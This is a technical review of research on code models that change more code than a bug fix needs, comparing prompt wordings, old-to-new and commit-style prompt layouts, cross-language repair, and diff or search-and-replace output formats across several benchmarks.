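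The strong form of the pretraining hypothesis holds that a learned habit outweighs the instruction. Gemini's 40-point difference is hard to reconcile with this, because the model made much smaller repairs when asked. GPT-5.1-Codex fits the hypothesis better, since its precision stayed low even with the instruction. The wording of the request therefore explains much of the over-editing in some models but not in others.

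Zhu and colleagues suggest that, without such a limit, models act as if the user had asked for robust code. A programmer told to "fix my function" may leave the rest of the function as it is, while a model may also add handling for missing values, odd types and empty input. This would explain the defensive checks in many of the largest repairs. It doesn't obviously explain renamed variables or reordered statements, which rarely make a program more robust.

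Their suggestion also describes what models do but not where they learned it. Models could have learned it from instruction data with polished answers or from pretraining data filtered for completeness and readability. A reward based only on tests is a less obvious source, because an input check doesn't raise the reward unless a test exercises it. Such checks could still help during training if the hidden tests included unusual inputs.

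### Memorised solutions

Most of the programs in *Precise Debugging Benchmark* come from public coding benchmarks, so a model might replace the user's code with a correct solution from its training data. To test this, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5.1-Codex rewrite the reference solutions to do the same job with different code. A model then introduced bugs into the new versions.

Average precision was 73.0% on the original programs. It rose to 76.5% when one model both rewrote the programs and planted the bugs, and to 75.8% when different models did these two tasks. If the models being tested rewrote programs mainly because they recognised them, removing the familiar code should have raised precision by much more than 3 points.

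One could also argue the opposite, that memorisation would lower precision on reworded programs. A model that reproduced the original solution would restore an original program perfectly, because that solution is the benchmark's reference, but it would overwrite a reworded program with the old code. Precision didn't fall either, so memorised solutions are at most a minor cause here. The test doesn't show whether models replace code with common patterns learned from many programs, which is closer to the pretraining hypothesis.

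### Separating pretraining from later training

The experiments on rewards and requests are informative because the researchers changed one thing while keeping the model or its starting point the same. None of them varied the pretraining data this way, so the evidence that pretraining contributes to the problem comes from weaker comparisons.

Models from different companies over-edit to different degrees. In the measurements by Zhu and colleagues, Anthropic's Sonnet models improved from an excess of 0.278 for Claude Sonnet 3.5 to 0.151 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.101 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5, released about a year apart, scored 0.310 and 0.299. All of the leading coding models have presumably read enormous numbers of whole source files, so something else must account for most of these differences. Later training is the obvious candidate, but the companies may also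 have changed how many commits and other edits they include in pretraining.

The effect of instruction tuning is almost as hard to isolate. Chang and colleagues studied infilling and completion, while Mishra and colleagues recorded how many bugs the base models fixed but not how much code they changed. Before the new training in *QiMeng-PRepair*, 30% of the 7B model's working Python repairs changed more code than the reference fix, but the paper doesn't specify whether that model was the base or the instruction-tuned version. If it was the base version, pretraining alone was enough to produce substantial over-editing.

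The prompt would also complicate a direct comparison between a base model and its tuned version, because a base model doesn't reliably respond to requests. Researchers would have to show it a few worked repairs first, and those examples would influence how much code it changed. Giving both models the same examples would make the comparison fairer, but it would no longer measure how the tuned model behaves when a user simply asks for a fix.

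## Telling the model to keep the original code

The easiest way to get smaller edits is to ask for them. Zhu and colleagues tested this by giving models the same 400 broken functions twice, with prompts that differed only in one clause. The basic request was "What is wrong? Fix and complete my function." The other request added a preservation clause, "but keep as much of the original code as possible".

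The comparison covered 50 settings, each consisting of one model with extended reasoning either on or off. With the clause telling the model to keep the original code, average excess edit distance fell from 0.195 to 0.131, and added cognitive complexity fell by 26.6%. Average Pass@1 rose by 2.3 percentage points, from 81.5% to 83.7%. Excess edit distance fell in all 50 settings, and Pass@1 rose in 40. The table shows some of the largest and smallest changes.

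| Model | Excess edit distance | Tests passed (Pass@1) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 0.438 → 0.228 | 71.3% → 78.5% |
| o4-mini, high reasoning | 0.344 → 0.165 | 77.0% → 83.8% |
| GPT-5.4, with reasoning | 0.395 → 0.226 | 72.3% → 81.0% |
| GPT-5.4, without reasoning | 0.327 → 0.285 | 77.0% → 78.2% |
| GPT-5.5, without reasoning | 0.299 → 0.157 | 80.8% → 83.5% |
| GLM 5, without reasoning | 0.097 → 0.041 | 84.0% → 88.2% |
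| Claude Opus 4.7, without reasoning | 0.070 → 0.056 | 91.8% → 93.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.232 → 0.171 | 82.0% → 78.2% |
| Magistral Medium | 0.224 → 0.207 | 76.8% → 72.8% |
| Qwen3 235B 2507, without reasoning | 0.304 → 0.296 | 71.5% → 73.4% |

OpenAI's models reduced their excess editing the most, partly because they had the most to reduce. Claude Opus 4.7 was already making small edits and barely changed. But Qwen3 235B 2507 hardly changed either, even though it started with about as much excess editing as GPT-5.5.

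Reasoning made the clause much more effective for some models. The clause reduced GPT-5.4's excess by 0.168 with reasoning and by only 0.042 without it. GPT-5.4 made larger edits with reasoning than without under the basic request, but smaller edits with reasoning than without when the clause was added. The clause had about the same effect on GPT-5.5 with or without reasoning.

The higher pass rates are plausible for functions that are almost entirely correct, because a model can't break a line it copies unchanged. The pass rates of DeepSeek R1 and Magistral Medium instead fell by about 4 points each.

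Zhu and colleagues also drew eight answers per task from three models on 100 tasks, and the excess fell for all three, so chance in sampling doesn't explain the smaller edits. The clause also lowered the average excess of five open-weight models from 0.176 to 0.121, but more than half of each open model's working repairs still counted as over-edits.

Unclear requests don't seem to be the main cause of over-editing, because telling the model to keep the original code removed only about a third of the excess editing on average. It removed more than half in only five of the 50 settings. With this instruction, GPT-5.5 still had more than twice the excess that Opus 4.7 had without it.

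However, "as much as possible" is a fairly weak limit, because a model can follow it and still add checks that seem necessary. Zhu and colleagues tried three firmer instructions on one model, Qwen3-14B.

| Instruction to Qwen3-14B | Excess edit distance | Pass@1 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic request | 0.123 | 79.0% |
| Keep as much of the original as possible | 0.074 | 80.3% |
| Find the bug, then fix it | 0.050 | 81.3% |
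| Make the smallest possible patch | 0.035 | 80.8% |
| Change at most three lines | 0.024 | 79.3% |

The three-line budget removed about 80% of the surplus, twice as much as the original clause. But it suited this benchmark unusually well, because no reference repair touches more than two lines, and a user with an undiagnosed bug wouldn't know what budget to set. Asking for the smallest possible patch did nearly as well without requiring a budget, so the wording probably matters a lot, at least for this model.

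### The word "complete" in the basic request

Zhu and colleagues conclude that models over-edit by default, meaning unless a user asks for something else. But in their basic request, they do ask for something else. They tell the model to "complete" the function, and they introduce the code with "The function I have written so far is", as if it were a draft. A human programmer might reasonably take this as permission to finish the function and add input checks.

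The alternative instructions don't show whether this wording inflated the results, because they changed only the part about preserving code and were always compared with "Fix and complete". Without a condition that just said "Fix my function", we can't tell how much of the 0.195 comes from the models' habits and how much from the word "complete". The effect of the preservation clause is uncertain for the same reason, since the clause may have worked partly by counteracting that word.

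Other studies used basic prompts without that word, and models still over-edited. In *QiMeng-PRepair*, the prompt calls the model a "code fixer" and tells it to fix the snippet so that it solves the described problem. About 38% of GPT-4's working Python repairs changed more than the reference did. The unrestricted prompt in *Precise Debugging Benchmark* tells the model to debug the code without adding comments, and the resulting edits were very imprecise. That prompt asks for a "self-contained, corrected Python implementation", which might also encourage a model to write a fresh program.

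So "default" seems a fair description of the tendency, though Zhu and colleagues' figures may overstate its size. In all three studies, the prompt also described what the program should do, which gave the model everything it needed to solve the task from scratch. Someone who highlights a passage and types "fix this" provides much less, and models might behave differently with such a request.

### Explicit bans on rewriting

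The restricted prompt in *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (PDB) is much firmer than "as much as possible". It includes the instructions "ONLY fix the bugs. Make minimal edits." and "Do NOT generate a new solution based on the problem description." It also forbids reformatting correct lines and editing or adding comments.

Removing these restrictions caused the 40-point drop in Gemini 2.5 Pro's edit precision described earlier. The researchers infer that its apparent precision came largely from following the instruction rather than from awareness of how much it was editing. GPT-5.1-Codex, the least precise model, scored below 20% without the restrictions and 39.7% with them on the benchmark as a whole, so telling it to edit less seems to have roughly doubled its precision.

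These differences may exaggerate how much the size of the edits changed. As models rewrite more, they lose points for the extra lines and for working fixes that PDB's scoring software can't match to a bug. Those unmatched fixes could also explain why bug-level recall fell for every model under the unrestricted prompt, even if the models fixed as many bugs as before.

PDB describes instructions to keep the original code as "necessary but insufficient". No model exceeded 72% precision on the main benchmark, although failed repairs account for part of the shortfall. Working repairs in which a model regenerated the entire program are stronger evidence, because the prompt had specifically forbidden this.

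### When the instruction costs correct repairs

*QiMeng-PRepair* added one sentence to the end of its prompt: "Please make sure to make minimal changes to the buggy code." The table shows the effect on four models. As before, the last column is fix_1@1 divided by Pass@1, which is the share of working repairs that changed no more lines than the reference.

| Model and language | Pass@1 | fix_1@1 | Passing repairs within the limit |
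|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, Python | 84.5% → 86.9% | 52.2% → 62.6% | 62% → 72% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Python | 90.7% → 92.2% | 44.9% → 63.8% | 49% → 69% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, Python | 86.3% → 87.2% | 60.7% → 66.5% | 70% → 76% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, Python | 53.8% → 50.9% | 33.7% → 32.1% | 63% → 63% |
| GPT-4, Verilog | 69.5% → 56.0% | 2.3% → 22.1% | 3% → 40% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Verilog | 56.7% → 68.0% | 19.1% → 42.3% | 34% → 62% |
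| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, Verilog | 57.4% → 57.1% | 36.7% → 38.0% | 64% → 67% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, Verilog | 45.9% → 44.5% | 34.1% → 34.2% | 74% → 77% |

When asked for minimal changes, GPT-4 made much smaller Verilog repairs, but its Pass@1 fell by 13.5 points. One possible reason is that GPT-4 often couldn't find the fault in a chip description and had been succeeding by rewriting the whole description, which the request would rule out. With ten tries per bug, its chance of at least one working repair fell only from 89.5% to 84.4%, so it could still fix most of these bugs, but less reliably.

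Gemini 2.0 Flash gained 11 points of Pass@1 on the same Verilog programs while also making smaller edits. Asking for small edits in an unfamiliar language therefore doesn't always lower the pass rate, as it did for GPT-4. Both models are old now, and GPT-4's loss is more a reason to check pass rates when adding such an instruction than to expect the same loss from a current model.

The instruction to keep the original code had little effect on the two small Qwen models on Verilog, and none on the 3B model on Python. Size alone probably doesn't explain this, because Zhu and colleagues' preservation clause consistently reduced excess editing in instruction-tuned models from the same Qwen2.5-Coder family, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. If the PRepair models were base versions, which the paper doesn't specify, a weak response to an added instruction would be unsurprising. On Verilog, there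 was also less excess editing to reduce, since most of the models' working repairs were already within the limit.

The PRepair paper takes the mixed results as a sign that prompting makes models unpredictable and that training is necessary. It calls the improvements on Python limited, which seems too harsh given Gemini's 19-point gain in fix_1@1. The case for training is stronger on Verilog, where more than half of GPT-4's working repairs changed more code than the reference repair, even with the added sentence in the prompt.

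### What this means for the pretraining hypothesis

One clause telling the model to keep the original code reduced excess editing in all 50 settings and nearly halved it for GPT-5.5. This is hard to reconcile with the strong form of the hypothesis, that the habit of over-editing overrides the instruction. If it did, the clause should have had the least effect on the models that over-edit most, but most of them improved more than the others.

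A weaker form, in which the habit and the instruction both influence what the model writes, fits much better. Recall the 110-token function with five places where the model has a 10% chance of departing from the old code, and a 0.01% chance at each of the other 103 correct tokens. It copies the correct code intact 58% of the time. Suppose a preservation clause halves the risk at those five places. The chance of an intact copy becomes

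0.95⁵ × 0.9999¹⁰³ ≈ 0.77

The model would still make an unneeded change in almost a quarter of its repairs, even though the instruction to keep the original code had affected every decision that mattered. These probabilities are invented, but they show that a model can still over-edit without ignoring the instruction.

Some results do look more like an override. Qwen3 235B 2507 and GPT-5.4 without reasoning still made most of their surplus edits under the mild clause, and some models regenerated whole programs despite PDB's ban on doing so. Showing a model its own diff and asking which changes the fix needed could help explain these cases. If the model could identify the surplus lines, it would be less likely that it had misunderstood the limit.

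The experiments weaken the claim that the habit is too strong for instructions to control. They don't show whether models learn it in pretraining or from polished answers in instruction tuning, since a short instruction could override it just as easily in either case.

### What model developers recommend

Current guidance from developers suggests that prompts can reduce unrequested changes. In its section on "overeagerness", Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* says that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 tend to create extra files, add unnecessary abstractions and build in flexibility nobody requested. Its sample instruction limits the model to changes that are "directly requested or clearly necessary". It also rules out cleaning up the code around a bug fix, adding comments to unchanged code, and handling errors that can't occur, but still allows checks on user input and data from outside services.

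This acknowledgement contrasts with the study by Zhu and colleagues, where Opus 4.6 had one of the lowest excess scores. The study's tasks were short single functions, which give a model no opportunity to create extra files, so a model can do well on that benchmark and still overbuild in a real project.

Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* covers a later model and gives a similar instruction to prevent tidying and refactoring that the user didn't ask for. It associates the problem with higher "effort", a setting that controls how much work the model puts into a task, and recommends lower settings for routine work. Anthropic also says a brief instruction can now control most behaviours, and detailed instructions written for older models can make the output worse. A developer who upgrades might do better to test a one-sentence instruction than to keep a long list of bans.

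OpenAI's guide to GPT-6.2 advises developers to describe any behaviour that existing callers rely on. Its sample prompt tells the model to reuse the project's existing classes and methods, and to preserve what callers depend on before removing or merging code. This advice addresses the most damaging kind of over-edit, where a repair changes what a function does for the rest of the program. But a model could follow it and still rewrite a function from top to bottom, because it protects the code's behaviour and not its text. The same prompt opens by asking for thorough work that "completely fulfills the user's task". For editing prose, however, the guide does tell the model to keep the author's content and wording.

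Neither company gives figures for how much its suggested wording reduces the size of edits. Advice to rely on a model's defaults is also somewhat doubtful. OpenAI (2025) recommended very short prompts for GPT-5-Codex because its training had already built in many good coding practices. Yet its successor, GPT-5.1-Codex, made the least precise edits of any model in the PDB experiment when the prompt didn't ask for small ones. The comparison is a little unfair, since OpenAI intended GPT-5-Codex for agents and interactive tools, while the PDB experiment required a whole corrected program in one reply. Still, developers don't seem to have been able to count on small edits without asking for them.

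## Prompts that present a repair as a translation from old code to new

A developer can arrange a prompt so that a lightly edited copy of the original code is the natural continuation. An old-to-new prompt does this by showing the faulty code under one label and asking for the corrected version under another, as a translation exercise prints a French sentence above a space for the English one. If models over-edit because pretraining taught them to continue familiar kinds of document, this format should work better than only telling them to keep the original code.

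### One bug in three prompts

QuixBugs is a set of 40 classic algorithms, each with a bug. One of them finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Its last line, with the variables renamed and the code slightly shortened, is `return gcd(m % n, n)` but should be `return gcd(n, m % n)`. Because the second argument never reaches zero, the function keeps calling itself until the program crashes.

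A completion-style prompt gives the model a comment and the start of the code:

```
# Greatest common divisor, with the infinite recursion fixed
def gcd(m, n):
```

This prompt resembles the middle of an ordinary source file, so the model continues it as one. It might write a recursive body, a loop, or a call to Python's `math.gcd`. The old code isn't in the prompt, so the model can preserve it only by chance. The model might well go on to write a function for the least common multiple.

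Prenner and Robbes (2021), in *Automatic Program Repair with OpenAI's Codex*, used an old-to-new prompt instead:

```
### fix the bug in the following function
def gcd(m, n):
    if n == 0:
        return m
    return gcd(m % n, n)

### fixed function
```

A prompt that labels the old code and then the new resembles a tutorial or an exercise sheet, where the second block of code usually repeats most of the first. The label on the new code therefore makes the model more likely to keep copying the old function. The old function also shows roughly how long the answer should be. Once the new function is complete, the model is likely to write another label, and the software can use the start of that label as a stop sequence.

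A third option is to imitate a commit:

```
CODE BEFORE
def gcd(m, n):
    if n == 0:
        return m
    return gcd(m % n, n)

COMMIT MESSAGE
Fix infinite recursion in gcd

CODE AFTER
```

Training data made from commits uses special markers in place of these headings. The commit message, placed between the old and new code, indicates what kind of change to expect. "Fix infinite recursion in gcd" would normally come before a small edit, and "Rewrite gcd as a loop" before a large one. Each record ends with the new code, so a model trained on many records should also have learned to stop there.

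Neither layout guarantees a small edit. A tutorial might follow a clumsy function with a much cleaner one, and many commits add features. The labels make copying more likely only to the extent that the model has seen similar documents in which most of the code stayed the same.

### Codex and the "fixed function" template

Prenner and Robbes tested whether Codex could repair programs without any training for that task. They used greedy decoding and took one answer per prompt. They did not use the settings that penalise repetition, since most of the old function should reappear in the repaired version. Generation stopped if Codex wrote "###" or "///".

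They varied what went between the two labels. The Python programs came with docstrings, but the Java versions had none.

| Contents of the prompt | Correct Python programs, of 40 | Correct Java programs, of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty code and docstring | 23 | not tested |
| Faulty code only | 21 | 14 |
| Faulty code with a comment marking the bug | 19 | 14 |
| Docstring only | 18 | not tested |

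On the Python programs, Codex did as well as two repair systems from 2020 and 2021 trained specifically on bug fixes, which had repaired 19 and 21 of the same programs. Codex's training data may have included the correct versions, although it would probably have included the faulty ones too.

Adding the faulty code to the docstring raised the number of programs Codex solved from 18 to 23. Codex solved nine programs only with the code, including the greatest common divisor, and four only without it. For those four, the old code may have done more harm than good by giving Codex a mistake to copy. When Prenner and Robbes added example inputs and outputs for seven of the programs Codex had failed to repair, it fixed only one, which was among those four.

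Marking the faulty line didn't help overall. In Python, this may be because the hint, "### bug is here", began with "###", which was also a stop sequence. If Codex had copied the hint along with the code, its answer would have ended there. Prenner and Robbes don't mention this, and it wouldn't explain why the hints didn't help in Java, where they began with two slashes.

#### Extra functions, new names and repeated bugs

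Even with the labels, Codex sometimes wrote several functions, and Prenner and Robbes kept only the first. The stop sequences couldn't prevent this because they took effect only if Codex wrote another label, and it could start another function without one.

Codex also gave some functions slightly different names. Prenner and Robbes think it is natural for a model of source code to avoid defining two functions with the same name. In Python, a second definition silently replaces the first. In Java, a class with two methods that have the same name and parameter types won't compile. Real files therefore seldom define the same function twice, and once "gcd" has appeared after "def", a model trained on such files may assign a higher probability to another name the next time.

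If the prompt is read as a tutorial, the fixed function should also be named "gcd". But the labels are valid Python comments, so the whole prompt can also be read as one source file, in which a second "gcd" would be odd. Prenner and Robbes accepted the renamed functions as correct because software could restore the names. In a real project, each new name would be an unrequested change and would break any code that called the function by its old name. One remedy is to write the function's opening line under the second label, so that the model only has to complete the body.

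In several other cases, Codex repeated the program with its bug. Prenner and Robbes don't report how often this or the other problems occurred, so we can't tell how much over-completion their 21 and 23 correct programs include.

Their test on correct programs comes closer to measuring needless edits. They gave Codex the correct version of each Python program and changed the first label to ask for a fix to "a possible bug". Codex broke 6 of the 40 programs, altered 2 without breaking them, and apparently left the other 32 (80%) unchanged. The Qwen models that Zhan and colleagues tested in 2026 left only about a third of correct programs unchanged before their extra training. The prompt could explain the difference, but the programs were also different, and Codex had not been trained with instruction tuning or test-based rewards.

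### Prompting a model with the commit layout

A layout should work best if the model has seen it many times. Muennighoff, Liu and colleagues (2023) could test this in *OctoPack* with StarCoder, an open model with 16 billion parameters, because its pretraining had included commits in the order shown above. They inserted a bug by hand in each of 164 short functions, in six programming languages. The faulty code still ran but failed at least one test. The model received the tests but no description of what the function should do.

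StarCoder repaired an average of 13.4% of the functions when given a plain instruction such as "Fix bugs in gcd", and 30.5% when given the commit layout.

| Language | Plain instruction (Pass@1) | Commit layout (Pass@1) |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 8.7% | 32.7% |
| JavaScript | 15.7% | 33.6% |
| Java | 13.3% | 33.0% |
| Go | 20.1% | 31.9% |
| C++ | 15.6% | 31.6% |
| Rust | 6.7% | 20.2% |

The commit layout did slightly better than instruction tuning. OctoCoder, a version of StarCoder that Muennighoff and colleagues tuned on commits and conversations, averaged 27.0% with a question-and-answer prompt. In an easier version of the test, where a description of the function replaced the tests, the commit layout beat the plain instruction in five of the six languages, and the two were almost equal in Java.

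StarCoder could evidently repair many functions that it failed to repair when given a plain instruction. Seeing the old code can't explain the improvement, because the plain prompt also contained that code, followed by the instruction and the opening line of the new function. The obvious explanation is StarCoder's familiarity with the markers. Having to define the same function twice in what could pass for one file may also have hurt its performance on the plain prompt.

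A second experiment suggests that training on commits isn't enough by itself. Muennighoff and colleagues pretrained a much smaller model, with 1.1 billion parameters, entirely on commits in this layout. It repaired only 3.3% of the functions on average, and did no better overall than a model of the same design trained on ordinary files. They suspect the model was too small.

Tuning a model on this layout can also make it worse at other tasks, which people using a general assistant would probably not want. When Muennighoff and colleagues tuned StarCoder with the commit markers instead of questions and answers, its score for repairing Python functions rose slightly, from 30.4% to 31.1%, but its score for explaining code fell from 35.1% to 28.9%.

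#### Repair rates and the size of edits

Muennighoff and colleagues think tuning on commits probably taught OctoCoder to make "small, targeted changes". But they measured how many repairs worked, not how much code each one changed, so a model could have scored 30.5% with one-token patches or complete rewrites.

Their commit data gives mixed reasons to expect small edits. In the full collection, files averaged about 3,270 words both before and after the change. For tuning, they selected much shorter examples, partly so that each would contain more changed code. In this smaller set, the code grew from 59 words to 78 on average, and only about a fifth of the Python commits were bug fixes. Training on it could teach a model that the new version is usually longer than the old one. Keeping a repair small would then depend largely on the commit message.

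The failures they describe include both too little change and too much. WizardCoder, another model from 2023, returned one function without correcting a misspelled planet name. GPT-4, which received the code and then the instruction, correctly added a missing "+1" to another function but also changed two things that had been right, so the function still failed. On a third function, written in Rust, GPT-4 added the missing absolute value and also made an inner loop more efficient, which nobody had asked for.

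Bugs that required deleting code were the hardest for all four models with results broken down by bug type. WizardCoder fixed 45% of the Python bugs in which a value was wrong but only 11% of those with surplus code. To fix surplus code, a model has to leave out part of the old code, so a strong tendency to copy would make these bugs harder to fix.

### Keeping or deleting the old code

In *Examining Zero-Shot Vulnerability Repair with Large Language Models*, Pearce, Tan and colleagues compared prompts with and without the old code more directly. They wrote seven short programs with security flaws and asked several older models, including Codex, to repair them. Three of their five prompts deleted the flawed code, and two of those three added a short comment saying that the bug was fixed. The other two prompts kept the flawed code as a comment under the word "BUG" and put the word "FIXED"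 after it. One of these also included an error message.

The researchers collected 2,000 answers per prompt. They counted an answer as functional if it passed tests of what the program was supposed to do, and as safe if a security tool no longer found the flaw.

| Prompt | Compiled | Functional | Functional but still unsafe | Functional and safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old code deleted, no comment | 1,316 | 646 | 116 | 530 |
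| Old code deleted, first comment | 1,213 | 539 | 94 | 445 |
| Old code deleted, second comment | 1,204 | 592 | 126 | 466 |
| Old code kept | 1,345 | 1,140 | 475 | 665 |
| Old code kept, with error message | 1,315 | 1,104 | 414 | 690 |

Without the old code, 48% of the answers that compiled were functional, and 19% of the functional ones still had the flaw. With it, these figures rose to 84% and 40%. The models seem to have carried over more of what the old code did, including the flaw. Including the old code was still better overall because it produced more answers that were both functional and safe.

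One of the programs greeted visitors on a web page without making their names safe to display. When the old line was deleted, a model wrote a safe greeting but left out the paragraph tags around it, which nothing else in the prompt mentioned. A model that saw the old line as a comment kept the tags and made the name safe, which is the benefit expected of an old-to-new prompt.

The advantage didn't hold on 12 real vulnerabilities in open-source C projects, where the short prompts without the old code did best. Pearce and colleagues suggest that the longer programs may already have supplied enough context, or that the error messages were less useful. They also judged that most of the patches that passed the tests were probably unreasonable, so these results are weak evidence of which prompt produces better repairs.

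For the real projects, Pearce and colleagues also needed a way to decide where each repair ended, because a model might go on writing the rest of the file. They included at least two lines of sound code in the commented-out block, hoping the model would copy them after its repair. Their software then looked for at least 30 characters of output that matched the original code after the bug, and discarded everything from that point on. If it found no match, it looked for shorter matches, down to five characters.

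### What the comparison with translation gets wrong

Repair systems treated bug fixing as translation before large language models became common. Researchers trained models on pairs of faulty and corrected code, just as others trained models on pairs of English and French sentences. In *Patching as Translation*, Ding and Devanbu (2020) argue that the comparison is misleading, because a repair has to change a program's meaning while keeping most of its text, whereas a translation should keep a sentence's meaning while changing nearly all its words.

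With colleagues, they collected about 60,000 one-line fixes from popular Java projects. Just over half changed a single token, as in this example:

```
-if (level >= damage - damage / 2)
+if (level <= damage - damage / 2)
```

Copying the faulty line exactly gets nine of its ten tokens right. On BLEU, a standard score for the overlap between a translation and a reference, the faulty lines averaged 0.61 when compared with their corrections. The best translation systems of the time scored about 0.4, so a program that only copied its input would have scored higher than they did.

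The same problem appeared in training. After ten passes through the data, their model predicted 83% of tokens correctly but produced only 4.5% of fixes in full. Further training raised token accuracy by two points but nearly tripled the share of complete fixes. The model first learned to copy, and later learned some of the changes needed for the fixes.

A tendency to copy also limits the variety of a model's guesses. Many repair systems generate a list of candidate patches and test each one. The candidates from Ding and Devanbu's translation model usually differed by only a few tokens, and its top five included the right fix only slightly more often than its first guess did. Ding and Devanbu also trained a version that pointed to the tokens to remove and wrote only the replacement. Its first guess was right for 4.3% of bugs, compared with 3.3% for the translation model. With 25 guesses, the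 translation model found the right fix slightly more often (8.2% to 7.8%), because the edit-based model's guesses tended to target a single location.

Some of this criticism describes an advantage for a user who wants a minimal patch, since the new version should differ from the old one by only a few tokens. But the model may change nothing, as Codex sometimes did and as Samant's small Java model did in most of the outputs he inspected. An old-to-new prompt has to make copying likely while still letting the model change the code at the bug.

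Another of their objections, that the model often lacked the information it needed, is weaker now. Nearly 90% of the fixes contained at least one token that wasn't in the faulty line. For example, developers had repaired the line "LOG.error(e);" in one place by changing the call to a warning, and in another by adding a message about unreadable settings. No model could choose between these from the line alone, but a current model usually receives the whole function and a description of the problem. Ding and Devanbu's models were also small and trained only on these fixes, so their low success rates don't apply to a large pretrained model.

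### Repair by way of another programming language

Some systems literally translate between programming languages. *Unlocking LLM Repair Capabilities Through Cross-Language Translation and Multi-Agent Refinement* (Luo, Klein and colleagues, 2026) describes LANTERN, a program that deals with bugs a model has failed to fix directly. The model translates the faulty program into another language, repairs it there, and translates the result back. The idea is that a model may be better at repairing C++ or Python than a less common language such as Rust.

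Translating buggy programs into another language, fixing them there and translating them back worked well on 5,068 bugs from programming contests in 11 languages. With DeepSeek-V3, the chance that at least one of ten tries fixed a Rust bug rose by 22 percentage points, from 65.6%. About 7.6% of the bugs that the model fixed in the other language were no longer fixed after the translation back.

This is close to the opposite of an old-to-new prompt. The model rewrites the whole program at least twice, and it bases the final version on repaired code in a different language instead of copying the user's text. Names, comments and layout could change even where the behaviour stays the same.

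A program repaired by LANTERN can end up very different from the original. In one case, a short Python program counted the numbers in a range that have exactly one zero in binary, and it was too slow because it checked every number. The model's C++ version instead generated only the few numbers that fit the pattern, and the final Python version kept that method. The large rewrite was justified because the old method was the problem. But for a wrong operator in working software, translating the program to another language and back would risk many changes for no benefit. Luo and colleagues judged repairs by whether they passed the tests, so the size of the edits is unknown.

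### How to test whether the layout reduces unneeded edits

None of these studies compared the number of unneeded edits under completion-style and old-to-new prompts. Xu and colleagues didn't either, although D4C's worked example also showed an old and a new version. The claim that old-to-new prompts produce smaller edits is therefore an inference, based mainly on Pearce and colleagues' finding that models kept more of the old behaviour when they could see the old code, and on how readily models copy text in general.

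The effect may also be smaller for current chat models than these older results suggest. A user who pastes in a function and asks for a fix has already shown the model the old version, so labeling the new one more clearly might add little. But the basic request that Zhu and colleagues used presents the code as an unfinished draft, whereas an old-to-new prompt would present it as a finished version that needs one correction.

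Their 400 broken functions would suit a direct test. Every prompt would contain the same old code and the same description of the task, and none would ask the model to preserve anything. Each would end with the function's opening line, so that the model always had to return a whole function under the original name. Only the framing would differ:

- The code is a draft for the model to fix and complete.
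- The code is an old version, and the model writes the new version.
- The code is the "before" part of a commit, with a short message about the bug.
- The code is "version 1", and the model writes "version 2".

If the neutral label "version 1" in the last prompt led to smaller edits than a label that called the code faulty, the word "bug" might be making the model distrust the lines around it, as Zhu and colleagues suspect.

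The main measure would be excess edit distance, calculated only for functions that the model repaired under every prompt. Otherwise, a prompt that repaired only the easiest bugs might appear to produce smaller edits. The researchers would also need to count how often the model returned buggy code unchanged, and include some correct functions to see how often it left those unchanged. Several samples per function would show whether the differences were larger than chance variation.

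Running the test on both a base model and its instruction-tuned version would give more evidence about the pretraining hypothesis. Both would receive the same prompts, and the opening line would let even the base model answer without worked examples. If the old-to-new framing reduced excess edits in the base model, that would show that the kind of document it was continuing matters. If the framing had an effect only in the tuned version, the labels would probably be working as an instruction.

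## Output formats that limit what the model can change

A prompt can make a model more likely to copy the original code unchanged, but a model that writes out the whole program can still change any part of it. Restricted output formats remove most of the copying. The model writes only the change, and software inserts it into the original file, so the rest of the file stays the same.

### One fix in four formats

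Take a file with two functions, numbered here for reference, in which the second has a bug:

```
 1  def smallest(values):
 2      best = values[0]
 3      for v in values:
 4          if v < best:
 5              best = v
 6      return best
 7
 8  def largest(values):
 9      best = values[0]
10      for v in values:
11          if v < best:
12              best = v
13      return best
```

Line 11 should have ">" instead of "<".

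In whole-file output, the model writes all 13 lines with line 11 corrected, and software overwrites the old file. Software can always apply the answer, but the model can change any line. It might replace both loops with calls to Python's `min` and `max`, or rename `best`. Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *To Diff or Not to Diff?*, note that models also sometimes put an informal placeholder where unchanged code should be. If the model wrote "rest of file unchanged" in place of the first function, software that saved the answer as written would delete that function.

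In infilling, a person or a program marks a gap for the model to fill. If the gap is line 11, the model sees the code on both sides and writes only `if v > best:`, which the software puts in the gap. The other 12 lines can't change. But if the gap is at line 13, the model can't fix the faulty comparison. It could write `return max(values)` instead, which gives the right answer but leaves a useless loop above it. Infilling also doesn't limit how much the model writes inside the gap.

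A unified diff is the format that version-control tools such as Git use to show changes:

```
@@ -8,6 +8,6 @@
 def largest(values):
     best = values[0]
     for v in values:
-        if v < best:
+        if v > best:
             best = v
     return best
```

The header gives the hunk's first line (8) and length (6), first for the old file and then for the new one. The unmarked lines are context, and software applies only the marked changes. If the model writes 7 instead of 8 in the header, software that relies on the number alone will delete line 10, the start of the loop, and the program will no longer run. More careful software compares the context with the file and rejects a patch that doesn't match.

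With search and replace, the model quotes the old text and gives the new text:

```
SEARCH
        if v < best:
REPLACE
        if v > best:
```

This edit goes wrong because line 4 is identical to line 11. Software that replaces the first match breaks `smallest` and leaves `largest` unrepaired, while stricter software rejects the edit. The model has to quote enough code to make the search text unique, which here means copying lines 8 to 11, because lines 9 to 13 are the same as lines 2 to 6. A single wrong space can also make the search fail. Claude models use an editing tool that requires an exact match, including whitespace and indentation, according to Anthropic's documentation, *Text editor tool*.

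### Large edits in restricted formats

Diffs and search-and-replace blocks have no maximum size. A diff can delete every line of a 13-line program and insert 60 others, and a search block can contain the whole file. These formats protect only the text that the model leaves out of its edit, and they don't require it to leave any out.

There are reasons to doubt *QiMeng-PRepair*'s suggestion that repairs to whole files and projects naturally favour small edits, because models usually write patches for them. Claude Code normally edits by search and replace, yet in the Precise Debugging Benchmark only about half of the lines it changed needed changing. When Wang-Lin and colleagues limited a model to one search-and-replace edit per round, it broke correct programs more often than when it returned the whole file.

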